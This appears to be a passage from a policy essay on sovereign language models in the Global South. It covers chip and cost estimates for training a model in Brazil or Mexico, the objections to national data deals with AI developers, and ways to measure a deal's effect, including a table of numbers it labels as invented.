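Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South*, estimated the cost of training a useful model below the frontier in Brazil or Mexico. They assumed 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly what the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and calculated the number of chips as:

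chips = total operations ÷ (training time in seconds × peak speed × share of peak achieved)

The formula gives 349 H100 chips for 90 days of training, assuming each chip has a peak speed of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 55.2 per cent of that speed. Older A100 chips are much slower, so the same job takes 2,240 of them. The table gives the researchers' total costs for hardware and electricity.

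| Chips and training time | Chips needed by the formula | Brazil | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 90 days | 349 | $13.9 million | $13.9 million |
| H100, 150 days | 210 | $8.4 million | $8.4 million |
| A100, 90 days | 2,240 | $32.6 million | $32.5 million |
| A100, 150 days | 1,344 | $19.7 million | $19.6 million |

The Brazilian figures are inconsistent. Malagon and colleagues state that Brazil charges a 16 per cent duty on imported chips and Mexico charges none. The duty should add more than $2 million to the cost of Brazil's 90-day H100 option, but their totals for the two countries are almost identical.

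The assumed speed is a bigger problem. It can be checked against A.X K1, a South Korean national model from a group led by SK Telecom. According to CNAS, the group trained it on about 10 trillion tokens in 73 days, using 1,024 to 1,536 H200 chips, which have the same peak speed as H100s. The model uses 33 billion parameters for each token, so at six operations per parameter per token, training took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

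At the Korean group's pace, Malagon and colleagues' model would need roughly 1,260 to 1,890 chips for 90 days. At their price of $42,900 per chip, including the surrounding equipment, the hardware would cost between $54 million and $81 million before any duty, which is more than the $52 million they consider affordable. Training for 150 days would cut that to between $32 million and $49 million, so their advice to train for longer is still sound.

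Renting chips for the same run would be cheaper, at about $4 million to $12 million (2.7 million to 4.1 million chip-hours at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour), but the country would own no computers afterwards. None of these figures includes staff, data or experiments.

Brazil and Mexico could afford this, but Iceland's yearly budget for language technology would not cover it. Even Brazil would get only a rough equivalent of DeepSeek-V3, a model now two years old whose weights anyone can download for free. Adapting a newer open model would usually be a better use of the money. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) similarly advises that developing countries need to adapt AI to their own languages, institutions and data, but don't need to build all-purpose models.

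Being able to build or adapt a model also affects a country's bargaining with developers. A country that could adapt an open model to work acceptably in Portuguese or Swahili for a few million dollars has no reason to give a developer its health records in exchange for the same capability.

### The case against deals

Critics argue that the deals mostly help states that already have leverage. The development technology blog ICTworks calls sovereign AI a sales channel for chips, and notes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has been the idea's loudest advocate. It also reports that low-income countries have less than 0.1 per cent of the world's capacity in data centres that rent out space. ICTworks expects governments with so little capacity to run their national models on foreign chips, under terms they can't renegotiate.

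States with leverage may not use what they get to help any particular group of people. In *Datacenter Delusions*, Leicht lists four things a country could want enough computing power to do: run sensitive services at home, meet all domestic demand, train specialised models, or train frontier ones. He thinks most middle powers are buying chips without aiming at any of these. He thinks the UAE may be an exception, because it might acquire enough computing power to sell it to the world as others sell oil. None of the four aims is to serve people whom models currently serve badly, although training specialised models could include that.

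Data gives leverage to some countries that have no other kind. Iceland has little influence in the chip market, yet it got OpenAI's attention by offering text and skilled speakers. Small communities can also work together. CNAS's index includes Latam-GPT, a Latin American model project based in Chile, and a shared European space for language data. The benefits can also reach people outside the country that signs a deal. If Kenya supplied good Swahili text to a global model, Tanzanians would get better answers without negotiating anything. But Fula speakers will gain little from this until some institution can organise them and their texts.

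A second objection is that the deals lock countries in. Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations told GZERO Media that once a country adopts American AI infrastructure, switching to Chinese alternatives becomes politically and technically harder. Building a national data centre may only shift the dependence to chipmakers, since Nvidia supplies the graphics chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks.

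But countries without deals depend on the same companies, often on worse terms. Lock-in comes mostly from hardware and long service contracts, which a government can keep separate from its data. A government that owns complete copies of its ratings and tests can move to another developer's model fairly cheaply, as Miðeind did with its translation system. CNAS found that the share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent between April and August 2026, although some governments may not have named their partners.

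The third objection is that deals draw effort away from open datasets that every developer could use. If an exclusive contract guarantees that one developer will use a country's data, and 30 per cent of the country's AI users choose that developer's products, the data helps 30 per cent of users. If the government publishes the data instead, and each developer has a probability u of using it, the data helps an expected share u of all users. The objection therefore matters when u is above 30 per cent, because publishing would then be expected to help more users than the contract.

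Defenders of deals can reply that u may be quite low. Iceland's text was free, yet DeepSeek R1 inflected Icelandic badly. A deal can also get engineers to work on a language, as when Miðeind's complaints about rare letters reached OpenAI. The small share of data projects in CNAS's index is weak evidence that deals crowd out open data, because a dataset costs far less than a data centre and a count of projects doesn't measure effort. A government can often do both, as Iceland did, by publishing the text and offering developers ratings and advice. This answers the objection for text that a government is free to publish, but not for health records or for recordings that a community wants to keep under its own control.

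### Isolating the effect of a deal

Training the same model with and without a country's data would show what the data adds. This could overstate the deal's effect, because the developer might have found similar text elsewhere without a deal.

Outsiders can better estimate a deal's effect by comparing changes in scores. Suppose developer A signs a deal with Iceland and developer B doesn't, and neither has a deal with Malta, whose language also has few speakers. The numbers below are invented.

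| Developer | Icelandic, before and after | Maltese, before and after | Extra gain in Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with the deal | 60 to 80 | 55 to 70 | 20 − 15 = 5 points |
| B, without it | 58 to 75 | 54 to 70 | 17 − 16 = 1 point |

A's Icelandic score rose by 20 points, but most of that is general progress, since its Maltese score rose by 15. B's Icelandic score rose by one point more than its Maltese score, which suggests that Icelandic was getting slightly easier for models in general, perhaps because more of it had appeared online. Subtracting that point from A's 5-point difference leaves an estimated effect of 4 points. If Iceland had published its data, B might have gained its extra point from Iceland's work, and subtracting it would hide part of the benefit.

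One pair of languages proves little, because scores in small languages vary a lot from one model to the next. Iceland also wasn't chosen at random. It had spent years building language resources, so its models might have improved faster than Malta's even without a deal.

A lottery would solve this. Suppose 20 language communities want to work with a developer that can take on only ten a year. The developer could draw ten by lot, start work with the other ten a year later, and have an independent body test its model in all 20 languages before and after the first year. If changes in score typically vary by about 6 points between languages for unrelated reasons, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be about 5 points. The comparison would detect a gain like the ones Claude made in Yoruba, but could easily miss a gain of 2 points.

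To show who benefits from the computing power, a government would need to publish how many chip-hours go to local hospitals, universities and companies, how many go to customers abroad, and what each group pays. Testing a model's language would not provide this information.
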